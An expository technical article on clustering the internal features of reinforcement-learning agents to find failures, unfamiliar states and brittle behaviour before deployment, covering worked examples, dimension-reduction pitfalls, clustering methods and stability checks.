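# Using clusters in a reinforcement-learning agent's internal features to find risky behaviour before deployment

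## What the clusters are and what they are supposed to reveal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that controls something like a game character, a car or a robot, by trial and error. The agent acts on what it observes and receives a numerical reward, and training changes the program to increase its total reward. The agent usually chooses its actions with a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights how the agent will behave in situations that the tests left out. One way to study the network is to run the trained agent, record the numbers the network computes between observation and action, and group situations that produce similar numbers into clusters. Analysts then search the clusters for situations in which the agent fails, follows the wrong cue or meets something its training did not cover, ideally before anyone deploys it. The practice began in 2015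 as a way to understand networks that played video games. Analysts later began using it to warn of danger, which relies on claims that the early work did not set out to test.

### A car in a valley

Mountain Car, an exercise from Andrew Moore's doctoral thesis of 1990, is small enough to show all the parts. The version below follows Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, a page in the documentation of a library of test environments. A car starts near the bottom of a valley and must reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The *state* consists of two numbers, the car's position x and its velocity v. The agent has three *actions*, a = 0 (accelerate left), 1 (coast) and 2 (accelerate right), and each time step changes the state by

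v′ = v + 0.001(a − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3x), x′ = x + v′.

At x = 0, partway up the right-hand slope, gravity reduces the car's velocity by 0.0025 each step, while full throttle adds only 0.001. A car that starts from rest at the bottom therefore has to back up the left slope first to gain speed. The *reward* is −1 per step. A *rollout*, or episode, is one recorded run. It ends when the car reaches x = 0.5 or after 200 steps, so the total reward is minus the number of steps.

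The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. Some agents choose by way of a value estimate, or *Q-value*:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, with a factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and the car will need 30 more steps after accelerating right, that action has a Q-value of about −30. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

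The network's *hidden layers* lie between the observation and the output, and each turns one list of numbers into another. The *internal features* of a state are the numbers in one or more of these layers. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, trained an agent on a version of Mountain Car with a continuous throttle. The second-to-last layer of the agent's network has 64 units, so every pair (x, v) becomes a point in a 64-dimensional space. They ran the agent from 100 starting states spread over a grid and used an algorithm to group stretches of the resulting paths into clusters. A *cluster* is a group of points that an algorithm puts together because they are close to each other or lie in one dense region.

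There is a reason to expect closeness in this space to mean something. In many networks the Q-values come from the last hidden layer h(s) by a linear map, Q(s, ·) = W h(s) + b. For any two states s and s′ it follows that

‖Q(s, ·) − Q(s′, ·)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖h(s) − h(s′)‖,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. States with nearly the same features must have nearly the same value estimates. The action itself is less well behaved, because the agent picks the largest Q-value, and where two are almost tied a tiny shift in the features flips the choice. Nor does the inequality cover what happens after the action.

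### Why average reward is not enough

A *failure* is an outcome the analyst has defined in advance as unacceptable. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) treats it as a yes-or-no result c(x, Z) of one rollout, where x is the starting condition and Z is all the chance events that the tester neither controls nor observes. The failure probability is then p = E[c(X, Z)], with X drawn from the starting conditions that the environment produces. In the paper's experiments, a simulated racing car failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet failed if its head dropped below a fixed height.

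Average reward can conceal such events. Suppose one Mountain Car agent reaches the flag in 110 steps in 999 of 1,000 rollouts and runs out of time in the other. Its average reward is −110.09. A second agent reaches the flag in 111 steps every time, so its average is −111, and ranking by average reward favours the agent that sometimes fails.

A different problem with counting failures directly is that rare failures take many episodes to find. The median humanoid agent that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after training on 300,000. At that rate, a test of 20,000 random episodes would miss the fault about five times in six, and a test as long as the whole training run would still miss it about one time in fifteen. When they compared 50 versions of the agent by random testing, 36 never fell, so the test could not rank them against each other. This is the main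 reason to want another signal. If the agent's internal features showed which situations were worth testing, analysts could concentrate their rollouts on those.

### Unfamiliar, failing and brittle

In this report, *out-of-distribution* describes situations that differ from those the agent trained on, whether in appearance, dynamics, goals or the behaviour of other agents. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is narrower and statistical, covering only inputs not drawn from the training distribution. Engineers monitor for such inputs because networks tend to do worse on data unlike their training data, though they sometimes fail on familiar inputs and do well on unfamiliar ones.

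A car at rest at x = 0.3, high on the right-hand slope, is in an unfamiliar state, because in ordinary runs it passes that point at speed. A policy that always accelerates in the direction of motion still succeeds there, because the car rolls back, climbs the left side and returns with more than enough speed. Remman and Lekkas found nearly the opposite, an agent that chose poorly in states that were probably familiar. From x = −0.35 with a small rightward velocity, their agent drove at the hill, then rolled back partway up. Forcing one step of leftward acceleration at the start raised the total reward from 17 to 22. From rest at x = −0.7, forcing three steps to the right raised it from 37 to 41. Their version gives a reward of 100 at the goal and −1 for every other step, so the corrections shortened the runs by five and four steps. Both states lie in the part of the valley where the car swings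 back and forth to gather speed, though Remman and Lekkas did not count how often training had visited them. The car also reached the flag every time, so these choices were wasteful but not failures. The humanoid's falls are a firmer example of a familiar situation that ends badly, because Uesato and colleagues drew its starting poses from the same distribution as in training.

Image classifiers show both exceptions. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of test pictures in steps, and accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. They ask at which step the pictures became out-of-distribution, and there is no good answer. At the first step, most pictures are visibly altered, but the network still labels four in five correctly. It also mistakes a frog for a ship in one of the unaltered pictures.

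*Brittleness* is a sharp loss of performance or safety after a change that a sound policy would cope with, so identifying it also requires a judgement about what the agent should be able to manage. For example, a car might learn to drive left for a fixed number of steps and then accelerate fully to the right. This works perfectly until someone weakens the engine by a tenth, and then the car stalls below the flag. A policy that responds to the car's actual velocity would swing back for another run. The car's position and velocity may stay within their familiar ranges throughout, but the way one state leads to the next has changed.

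### How the practice began

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. To see how the network organised its input, they recorded the activations of its last hidden layer during play of *Space Invaders* and mapped them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together when it reduces high-dimensional data. Screens that looked alike landed near each other on the map. So did some screens that looked different but for which the network predicted similar scores, which suggested that the features represented more than appearance.

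Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, turned t-SNE maps into a method for analysing trained DQNs. They let the networks play *Breakout*, *Seaquest* and *Pacman*, recorded the last hidden layer's activations for 120,000 game states and mapped them. Then they wrote programs for each game that extracted descriptions a person would use, such as the ball's direction, the oxygen left in a submarine or the number of lives, and coloured the map by each in turn. In *Breakout*, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, three groups of points corresponded to digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall and several others to keeping the ball above it. One group consisted of states produced by an emulator bug that let the ball through before the tunnel was open.

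The maps also exposed weaknesses. In *Seaquest*, the player earns a large bonus for collecting six divers and surfacing with them. The network had separate groups for states with a diver on board, but an available diver did not raise its value estimates. The agent sometimes fired at divers as if they were enemies, and it never collected more than two. The average score alone would not have explained why the agent played poorly.

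In an extended version of the paper, Zahavy and colleagues made an early attempt to use clusters as an alarm. From 100 recorded games, they estimated how the agent moved between clusters in its best games and in its worst, and they tested the resulting model on another 60. When the movements in a test game began to look more like those of the bad games, they pressed an imaginary "eject button" that would hand control to a person. The games without an ejection had a higher average reward than the whole test set, by 36% in *Breakout*, 20% in *Seaquest* and 4.7% in *Pacman*. Nobody took over in the ejected games, so the gain comes from leaving out the flagged games. This is some evidence that cluster histories help predict results under the conditions in which the model was built, but it doesn't show whether they help predict rare failures or results under changed conditions.

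In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) question how much the maps showed even about what the agent understood. They point out that these Atari games have fixed scenery, so states may be grouped together because their pixels match, not because the agent recognises something they have in common. They also object that t-SNE maps change with the random seed and that describing the clusters took manual work for each game. When they mapped an ordinary agent on *CoinRun*, whose levels vary, the points spread out without forming clear clusters.

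### Three claims that need separate evidence

Using clusters to look for risk relies on at least one of three claims: the agent treats states in the same cluster alike, failures concentrate in some clusters, or states far from every cluster are more dangerous. Published work often does not keep these claims separate.

Evidence for *similar treatment* has to come from the agent's actions and value estimates. On states that weren't used to form the clusters, these should vary less within clusters than between them, and the difference should be larger than when the analyst groups the raw observations instead. Otherwise the clusters may only group states that look alike. Zahavy and colleagues compared their chosen model with 10,000 models built on random clusters, none of which scored better on their criteria. This is a weak test, since random clusters are neither compact nor continuous in time.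 Remman and Lekkas found that clusters made directly in the 64-dimensional space mixed several kinds of behaviour; one held both states in which the car accelerated left and states in which it accelerated right. Reducing the space to 13 dimensions first gave 42 finer clusters instead of 17. Even then, two runs that began in the same cluster diverged, one going straight up to the flag and the other back up the left-hand hill.

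To show that *failures concentrate*, an analyst needs enough rollouts with recorded outcomes to compare each cluster's failure rate with the overall rate. The comparison must use fresh rollouts, because with many clusters some will have high failure rates by chance. A useful cluster must also contain states from before the failure is under way. In the Atari maps, all the final states of a game fell into one zone, and a cluster of dying submarines has a failure rate of 100% but is no use as a warning. Failures can be concentrated in some sense. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the humanoid agent, used it to choose starting poses, and reached a fall after a median of 33 episodes, against about 110,000 with random poses. But they used starting conditions, not internal features. *Learning from the Test* (2026) grouped failing runs by the sequence of states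 they passed through, and for *Walker2D*, a simulated two-legged walker, it still found hundreds of distinct patterns at the coarsest of three settings. Those groups are not clusters of internal features either, so the count does not carry over directly, but it is a reason not to assume that a complex agent fails in only a handful of ways.

One of the comparison methods in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) already relies on the claim that *distance means danger*. It computes 64 cluster centres from a robot policy's successful runs and predicts failure when the current features lie far from the nearest centre. To support the claim, researchers need to run the policy under changed conditions, record the outcomes, and show that distance separates the runs that fail from those that succeed. It is easier to show that distance detects the changed conditions, but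 that doesn't show that it predicts failure. Guérin and colleagues make this point about monitors for classifiers in general. They argue that researchers should score a monitor on how well it catches errors, because that is its purpose. A monitor that perfectly recognised unfamiliar inputs would still reject some correct answers and miss some errors on familiar inputs.

None of the three claims implies another. An agent may act the same way throughout each cluster yet fail at the same rate in all of them, because its failures come from slippery patches of road that can occur anywhere. Failures may be concentrated in a cluster of crowded junctions where the agent does something different each time. They may all occur in a dense, well-visited cluster while states far from any cluster are harmless, or all occur far from the clusters while every cluster is equally safe. An unfamiliar scene can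 also get a low distance score if the network maps it to almost the same features as an ordinary one.

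## Recording the agent's activations and grouping them

Clusters depend on both the network and the states the analyst records, so recording different runs of the same agent can give different clusters. A Mountain Car policy, for example, computes its features from position and velocity alone. A small change in either produces a small change in the features, so all the possible feature points lie on one continuous, curved surface. Clusters appear on this surface because the recorded runs pass through some parts often and others rarely, and because the network stretches some parts more than others.

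### Choosing the runs

Ordinary rollouts, which start the way runs will start in use, show fairly well which states are common, but they miss much of the state space because a well-trained agent tends to repeat itself. To cover more of it, Remman and Lekkas took their 100 starting states from an even grid of positions between −1.25 and 0.5 and velocities between −0.07 and 0.07, whereas the standard environment always starts the car at rest near the bottom. However, this makes a cluster's share of the data a poor guide to how common its states are in use. A cluster with a tenth of the grid data might hold one in a thousand of the states that occur in ordinary use.

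Random actions take the agent off its usual path more gently. If the analyst replaces 5% of the actions in a 110-step run with random ones, the agent has to recover from five or six small disturbances, and the recording includes states that are close to the ordinary ones but that ordinary runs miss. Changing the environment, with a weaker engine, new scenery or different traffic, takes the agent further from its usual path. It is better to leave these runs out when forming the clusters, because enough of them will form clusters of their own, making the states of a car with a weaker engine look as well established as any others. By placing these runs after the clusters are formed, the analyst can see whether they fall inside or outside the known clusters.

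Remman and Lekkas trained their agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), whose policy draws each action from a probability distribution, but they recorded runs in which the agent always took the mean of that distribution. This makes the runs repeatable but leaves out the states that unlucky draws would lead to. If the deployed agent will draw its actions at random, it should also do so in some of the recorded runs.

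### Choosing a layer and storing the features

Activations in early layers tend to reflect the observation, and those in late layers the action. Most analysts use the last hidden layer, where nearby points must have similar outputs. Many agents have more than one network. SAC, for example, trains one to choose actions and others to estimate their value. The choice of network matters when looking for risk, because two stretches of road may both require gentle braking although one is far more dangerous. The action network can produce similar activations for both, while a value network has to separate them.

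An agent with a memory complicates this further, because its features depend on what it saw earlier as well as on the current observation. In *CODEX*, Mathes, Inman and colleagues (2023) studied such an agent, DreamerV2. It learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how the environment will change after each action. They clustered the world model's states, each described by 2,048 numbers. These clusters reflect what the agent has learned about its surroundings, and its policy may still act differently on states in the same cluster. Neither Mathes and colleagues nor Remman and Lekkas compared layers, so there is little evidence for choosing one over another, but a single recording pass can store several.

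Each time step becomes one row of a table, containing the features, the observation, the action, any value estimates and the reward. The row should also include the rollout's identifier, the step number, the kind of run and how the run ended. Because the outcome applies to the whole rollout, a failed run of 110 steps produces 110 rows labelled "failed", including early ones from before anything had gone wrong. The analyst should therefore also store the step at which the failure happened.

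### Splitting by rollout

The analyst needs to keep some of the data out of the clustering to test the clusters on later. Setting aside a random fifth of the rows doesn't work, because the state at step 50, for example, is almost a copy of the states at steps 49 and 51. Both neighbours of a test row land in the test set only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The other 96% of test rows have a near-copy among the rows used to form the clusters, so almost any clustering will seem to carry over to new data.

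The analyst should therefore assign each rollout as a whole to either a clustering set or a test set, for example 80 rollouts for clustering and 20 for testing. In an environment without randomness, two rollouts from the same starting state are identical and must go in the same set. Every step fitted to the data, including the scaling and dimension reduction described next, should use only the clustering set.

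### Scaling

Grouping algorithms compare distances, so a unit whose activation varies between 0 and 50 will outweigh one that varies between 0 and 1. The usual remedy is to standardise each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This can go wrong in a hidden layer. Remman and Lekkas found that several of their 64 units were constant or closely followed other units. A constant unit can't be standardised because its standard deviation is zero, and standardising an almost constant unit inflates its tiny fluctuations until they count as much as the variation in any other unit. Standardising also doesn't fix duplication, since ten units that carry the same signal still count it ten times in the squared distance.

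An argument against standardising is that it changes which points are close, while the guarantee that close features have close value estimates holds for the features as the network computes them. It is reasonable to drop the constant units, run the analysis with and without standardising, and distrust clusters that appear in only one version.

### Reducing the number of dimensions

In many dimensions, distances between points become nearly equal. For two points whose d coordinates are all independent standard normal numbers, the squared distance has an average of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). The ratio of the standard deviation to the average is √(2/d), which is 100% in two dimensions, 18% in 64 and 3% in 2,048. Real features are correlated and behave as if they had fewer dimensions, but the problem is still serious enough that most analysts reduce the number of dimensions before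 grouping.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on, and keeps the first few. It is a linear projection, so it can bring points closer together but never moves them apart, and it preserves large distances well. Two separate groups may overlap in the projection if the direction between them has little variance. PCA also doesn't use the layer's output weights, so it can drop a direction that has a thousandth of the variance but still determines whether the car brakes, because the network multiplies it by a large enough weight.

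*t-SNE*, the method behind the early Atari maps, preserves neighbourhoods instead. For each point xᵢ it turns distances into probabilities of being a neighbour,

p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), with k running over all points except i.

The analyst sets the *perplexity*, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm adjusts each width σᵢ to match it. The algorithm then moves the points on a flat map until their neighbourhoods there, computed with a longer-tailed formula, match the originals as closely as possible.

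*UMAP* likewise connects each point to its nearest neighbours and finds a low-dimensional layout that keeps connected points close. People often use it before grouping, and *Using UMAP for Clustering*, a page in UMAP's documentation, shows why with pictures of handwritten digits. HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, put only 17% of the pictures in any cluster after PCA to 50 dimensions, but over 99% after UMAP to two dimensions. The clusters found after UMAP closely matched the ten digits. The page also warns that UMAP does not fully preserve density and can create false tears, which split one real group into several. Checking the clusters against the digits' true labels reveals such errors, but an agent's states have no true labels to check against.

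*PaCMAP* is designed to preserve both the overall layout and the neighbourhoods. It pulls near neighbours together and pushes other points apart. It also pulls together a third set of pairs, chosen by sampling six other points at random for each point and taking the second closest. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* and compared it with others on a scan of a mammoth. t-SNE broke the animal into spurious clusters and UMAP had trouble with its overall shape, while PaCMAP kept both the body and the toes recognisable. Success on a mammoth, whose true shape is known, is encouraging but doesn't guarantee success on an agent's features. Zhang and colleagues avoid a separate reduction step by training the agent's network to produce its own two-dimensional map.

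### Why the gaps and sizes in a map mislead

The sizes of groups in a t-SNE map, and the gaps between them, can mislead about how uniform or distinct the agent's behaviours are. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) tested t-SNE on data with known structure. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two came out about the same size, because the widths σᵢ adapt to local density. When one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another pair, the map showed the difference at a perplexity of 50 with 50 points in each cluster, but not at any perplexity tested with 200 points in each. t-SNE can also produce clusters that aren't in the data. At a perplexity of 2, 500 points drawn from a single featureless cloud in 100 dimensions formed convincing clumps.

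Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) explain part of this in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance in the data multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator of p(j | i) by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). These factors cancel, so the probabilities and the map stay the same.

For example, two clusters might have distances of 1 between points in the same cluster and 3 between points in different ones. Adding 99 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, gives 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and 10.4. Bergam and colleagues measure separation by the *silhouette score*, (b − a)/max(a, b) for each point, where a is its average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other one. In this example the score drops from 0.67 to 0.04, yet t-SNE produces the same map for both sets of data. They prove that for any clustered data set, there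 are other data sets with the same maps and a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes.

The exact construction can need almost as many dimensions as there are points, which is more than a 64-unit layer has. But independent noise spread over many units has a similar effect, because it adds about the same amount to every squared distance. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more equal as the number of dimensions grew, while the maps hardly changed. They add that this may be useful because it filters out the noise. So a gap in the map may well correspond to a real difference, but you can't tell from its width how large the difference is.

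Their result on outliers matters more for finding unfamiliar states. They prove that no finished t-SNE map can show a point as extremely remote, however remote it is in the data. In practice, outliers often end up inside the ordinary clusters. They tested this on 5,050 records of financial activity, of which 50 were fraudulent and stood apart from the rest. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate. A state far from anything the agent normally meets could likewise end up inside an ordinary cluster on a t-SNE map.

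A t-SNE map can also hide real clusters. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found data sets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show. Tuning did not help, because a better value of the quantity that t-SNE optimises could go with a worse picture of the clusters. Forming clusters on a t-SNE map, or judging them by how neat they look there, is therefore unwise. Distances and outliers need to be measured in the original features or after PCA.

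### Four ways of grouping

*K-means* requires the analyst to fix the number of clusters K. It looks for K centres μ₁, …, μ_K that make the sum of squared distances

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

as small as possible. It starts from a guess, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The sum falls or stays equal at each step, so the procedure settles, but it may settle on a poor solution that depends on the guess. Analysts usually run it several times and keep the best result. As scikit-learn's *Clustering*, a guide to the methods in a Python library, points out, k-means suits compact, rounded groups and responds poorly to elongated ones. In Mountain Car a run traces a long spiral through position and velocity, and k-means would chop it into pieces of similar length whether or not the agent's behaviour changes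 at the cuts.

A *Gaussian mixture* treats the points as draws from several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, width and tilt:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ),

where πₖ is the share of points that cloud k produces and Σₖ is its covariance matrix. Each state gets a probability of belonging to each cloud instead of a single label, and the density p(x) can double as an unfamiliarity score. To choose the number of clouds, analysts often use the *Bayesian Information Criterion*,

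BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L,

where n is the number of points, m the number of fitted parameters and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted mixture. They pick the mixture with the lowest BIC, so an extra cloud has to improve the fit enough to pay for its parameters. In 13 dimensions each new cloud adds 105 of them (13 for the centre, 91 for the covariance matrix and one for its share), and in 64 dimensions it adds 2,145.

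BIC assumes that the points are independent, and time steps are not. Suppose a new cloud in 13 dimensions raises ln L by 50 on 1,000 independent states. The fit term improves by 100, the penalty grows by 105 × ln 1,000 ≈ 725, and BIC rejects the cloud. If each state is recorded ten times, the fit term improves by 1,000, the penalty grows by 105 × ln 10,000 ≈ 967, and BIC accepts the cloud, although the data contain no new information. Consecutive steps of a rollout partly repeat each other, so BIC tends to favour too many clusters. Keeping only every tenth step helps, as does comparing mixtures by their likelihood on rollouts that were left out of the fit. Another option is a Dirichlet process mixture, which infers the number of clouds as part of the fit, though correlated rows could bias it in the same way. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) applies one to the hidden states of a language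 model.

*Density-based* methods look for crowded regions of any shape, separated by emptier space. DBSCAN, an older method, applies one density threshold everywhere. HDBSCAN in effect tries all thresholds. It gives each point a core distance, the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour (counting the point itself), and defines the separation of two points as the largest of their distance and their two core distances. It then links all points in the tree with the smallest total separation and cuts the links from the longest down. Pieces below a minimum size become *noise*, which belongs to no cluster. For example, if seven points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30, with m = 2 and a minimum size of three, the longest link has length 18 and joins 12 to 30. Cutting it leaves the point at 30 alone, as noise. Cutting the next longest, of length 8, leaves two clusters of three. HDBSCAN needs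 enough points to make a region look crowded, which is harder in many dimensions. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it does well up to about 50 or 100 dimensions and can become much worse beyond that.

*TRACLUS* groups stretches of a path instead of single states. It cuts each rollout's path through feature space wherever the path turns sharply, and replaces each stretch with a straight segment. The distance between two segments combines the perpendicular distance between them, how far one is shifted along the other, and the angle between them. A method modelled on DBSCAN then groups segments that have enough close neighbours. Unlike methods that look at single points, TRACLUS can put two rollouts that pass through the same region in opposite directions into different clusters.

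| Method | Analyst sets | States that fit nowhere | Labels for new states | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Number of clusters | Join the nearest cluster | Nearest centre | Compact groups of similar size |
| Gaussian mixture | Number and shape of clouds | Get a low density | Probability for each cloud | Stretched or overlapping groups in moderate dimensions |
| HDBSCAN | Minimum cluster size, m | Noise | Need an added rule | Irregular groups of uneven density in few dimensions |
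| TRACLUS | Distance threshold, minimum number of neighbours | Noise | Need an added rule | Manoeuvres that take several steps |

The column on new states matters because the analyst will later want to test the clusters on fresh rollouts. With HDBSCAN, the analyst can give a new state the label of its nearest clustered neighbours, or call it noise if they are too far away. The choice of grouping method also depends on the dimensionality reduction before it. UMAP's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends HDBSCAN or something similar for grouping UMAP's output, because the groups are often not round enough for k-means.

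States can also be grouped by criteria other than closeness. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a graph in which the strength of the link between two states depends on how near they are and how often the agent moves between them, then cuts the graph where links are weak. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, one of the groups contained movements that led to instability. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (Lehnert, Frank and Littman, 2022) groups states together if any given sequence of actions would bring the same rewards from each of them. This accounts for what happens after the current action, which distance between features does not, but it requires a learned model of future rewards.

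### The Mountain Car study

Remman and Lekkas combined most of these steps. They trained the SAC agent for 100,000 time steps, saved a copy every 1,000 and kept the best one. After recording the features, they used PCA only to decide how many dimensions to keep. The first 13 components explained more than 99.9% of the variance, a threshold they had set by trial and error, so they used PaCMAP to reduce the features to 13 dimensions. Because the features depend on only two numbers, they form a surface, and the need for 13 components shows how strongly the network bends it.

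Remman and Lekkas next applied TRACLUS. They chose its distance threshold with a rule from its creators, which minimises an entropy computed from how many neighbours each segment has, and used a similar rule to set the minimum number of neighbours. This left many segments labelled as noise. To avoid leaving them without a cluster, they moved each one to the cluster whose nearest segments were closest on average, and repeated this until nothing changed. This is harmless when describing typical behaviour, but it would remove the noise label, which is the most interesting one in a search for unfamiliar situations.

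Remman and Lekkas preferred the 42 clusters from the PaCMAP-reduced space to the 17 from the original 64 dimensions, because the 17 mixed different behaviours. It is hard to say how much PaCMAP contributed to the improvement, since dividing the same data into more clusters makes them smaller on average, and smaller clusters are almost by definition less mixed. Remman and Lekkas did not compare the 42 with an equally fine grouping of the original features, or of position and velocity alone.

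Some of the 42 clusters were also mixed, and these led to the main finding. They lay along the boundary between having enough energy to reach the flag directly and needing another swing up the left-hand hill, where one wrong push adds an extra swing. Two runs in this region started in a cluster that Remman and Lekkas interpreted as a drive to the flag, but one of them was the run that rolled back partway up the hill. They concluded that the policy had not learned this region correctly. They tested this by forcing the opening actions, which shortened two runs by five and four steps. The gains are real, since the environment has no randomness once the car has started, but each comes from a single starting state. They did not check whether the same correction helps across the region or makes some runs worse.

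The reasoning also has a weakness. Remman and Lekkas blamed mixed behaviour on the clustering when there were 17 clusters, but on the policy when there were 42. Either explanation can be right, and the clusters alone can't show which one is, though the forced actions did show this for two starting states.

Remman and Lekkas made several choices by eye. To set PaCMAP's number of neighbours, they compared many two-dimensional maps and picked the value that separated the data most clearly. This favours settings that produce gaps, whether or not the gaps are real. They also used plots and their own knowledge of the task to name the behaviours and choose which region to examine. They acknowledge that in such a simple environment, this knowledge alone might have been enough to find the fault.

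In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control*, Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas (2024) later tried a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft. They identified regions of the policy's features with PaCMAP and computed actions that would move the lander from one region to another. They turned a failed landing into a successful one, and a successful landing into a failure. An intervention like this gives better evidence that the regions are related to outcomes than a coloured map does. But the computed actions also changed the lander's physical path, so the change in features may not be what changed the outcome.

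### Doors and StarCraft

*CODEX* shows the approach working in one environment and failing in another. Mathes and colleagues reduced DreamerV2's world-model states with UMAP and grouped them with HDBSCAN, one episode at a time. In MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles, the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. One episode they describe as typical had 24 steps, which formed three clusters along an arc from start to finish. The first cluster ended at step 5, when the agent picked up the key, and a change of cluster at step 14 coincided with the door opening.

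The clusters follow one another in time, as expected, because consecutive states are similar. The timing of the breaks between clusters is more interesting. Mathes and colleagues inspected the episodes visually and could usually tell from the clusters when the door opened, but they did not count how often breaks matched events or fell elsewhere. Both events also change the image the agent sees, because the key disappears and the door looks different, so the same breaks might appear in a clustering of the raw images.

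In two small games based on the strategy game StarCraft II, HDBSCAN labelled every point of every episode as noise. Mathes and colleagues suspect that the results differed from those on MiniGrid because the agent had trained for longer on MiniGrid and MiniGrid is simpler. The 2,048 dimensions don't directly explain the result, because UMAP had already reduced them. HDBSCAN normally labels every point as noise when it can't split the data into at least two groups, so one continuous cloud could produce this result as readily as scattered points. Either way, an analyst has no clusters for which to calculate a failure rate. K-means would have returned however many clusters the analyst specified. HDBSCAN's failure to find clusters doesn't show whether the agent is safe.

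### Checking that the clusters are stable

Before interpreting clusters, an analyst should find out whether they survive small changes to the procedure. This requires a way to compare two groupings of the same states, and the standard one is the *adjusted Rand index*. Consider every pair of states, and let a be the number of pairs that both groupings put together and b the number that both keep apart. For n states, the plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree:

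RI = (a + b) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Unrelated groupings also agree on many pairs by luck, so the adjusted version subtracts the average E[RI] over random groupings with the same cluster sizes:

ARI = (RI − E[RI]) / (1 − E[RI]).

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for identical groupings, close to 0 for unrelated ones, and can be slightly negative. In an example from scikit-learn, one grouping divides six points into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another divides them into {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Of the 15 pairs of points, both groupings put two together and keep eight apart, so the unadjusted Rand index (RI) is 10/15, or 0.67. The average RI for random groupings is 0.56, so the ARI is only 0.24. Cluster names don't affect the result, which is useful because an algorithm numbers its clusters arbitrarily each time.

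In the digits example, the HDBSCAN clusters formed after PCA had an ARI of 0.05 with the true digits when the calculation counted all the noise points as one more cluster, and 0.998 when it left them out. HDBSCAN had labelled 83% of the data as noise. Readers can't tell this from the second figure alone, so analysts should always report the share of clustered points next to it.

The index is also insensitive to small clusters, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Suppose one run finds two clusters of 4,950 states and a third of 100, and a second run merges the 100 into one of the large ones. The ARI between the runs is still 0.98. To catch this, the analyst can match each cluster with its closest counterpart in the other run and divide the number of states the two share by the number that appear in at least one of them. For the small cluster, the result is 100 out of 5,050, or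 2%.

The easiest check is to repeat the dimension reduction and grouping with new random seeds. A harder one is to draw a new sample of rollouts, form the clusters again, and compare how the old and new clusters label states that were in neither sample. The analyst must resample whole rollouts, for the same reason as when splitting the data. If a cluster disappears when three rollouts are missing, it reflects those rollouts rather than the agent's general behaviour.

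Changing the number of clusters shows whether a pattern depends on one setting. Ideally, asking for more clusters divides the existing ones without reshuffling them. *Learning from the Test* merges failing runs step by step into larger groups and stops at 10%, 20% or 30% of the largest merging distance. Each higher threshold gives fewer failure patterns, so the number of "failure modes" found in an agent depends partly on the threshold chosen. Similarly, the minimum cluster size in HDBSCAN affects whether rare events form a cluster. In a separate analysis, Mathes and colleagues grouped short text descriptions of a StarCraft II episode. Descriptions of units forming and dissolving groups counted as noise with a minimum size of 20 but formed a cluster with a minimum of 10.

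Retraining the agent with a new seed is the most demanding check. The two networks' features can't be compared directly, because unit 12 in one doesn't correspond to unit 12 in the other. But the analyst can feed the same recorded observations to both agents, cluster each set of features separately and compute the ARI between the two sets of labels. If the ARI is low, the clusters may still describe the first agent correctly, but their descriptions can't be assumed to fit the next version. To follow how behaviour changes during training, *The Model Knows Another Way* passes all rollouts through one frozen copy of the network from before reinforcement learning. Because the feature space stays fixed, any movement between clusters must come from changes in behaviour.

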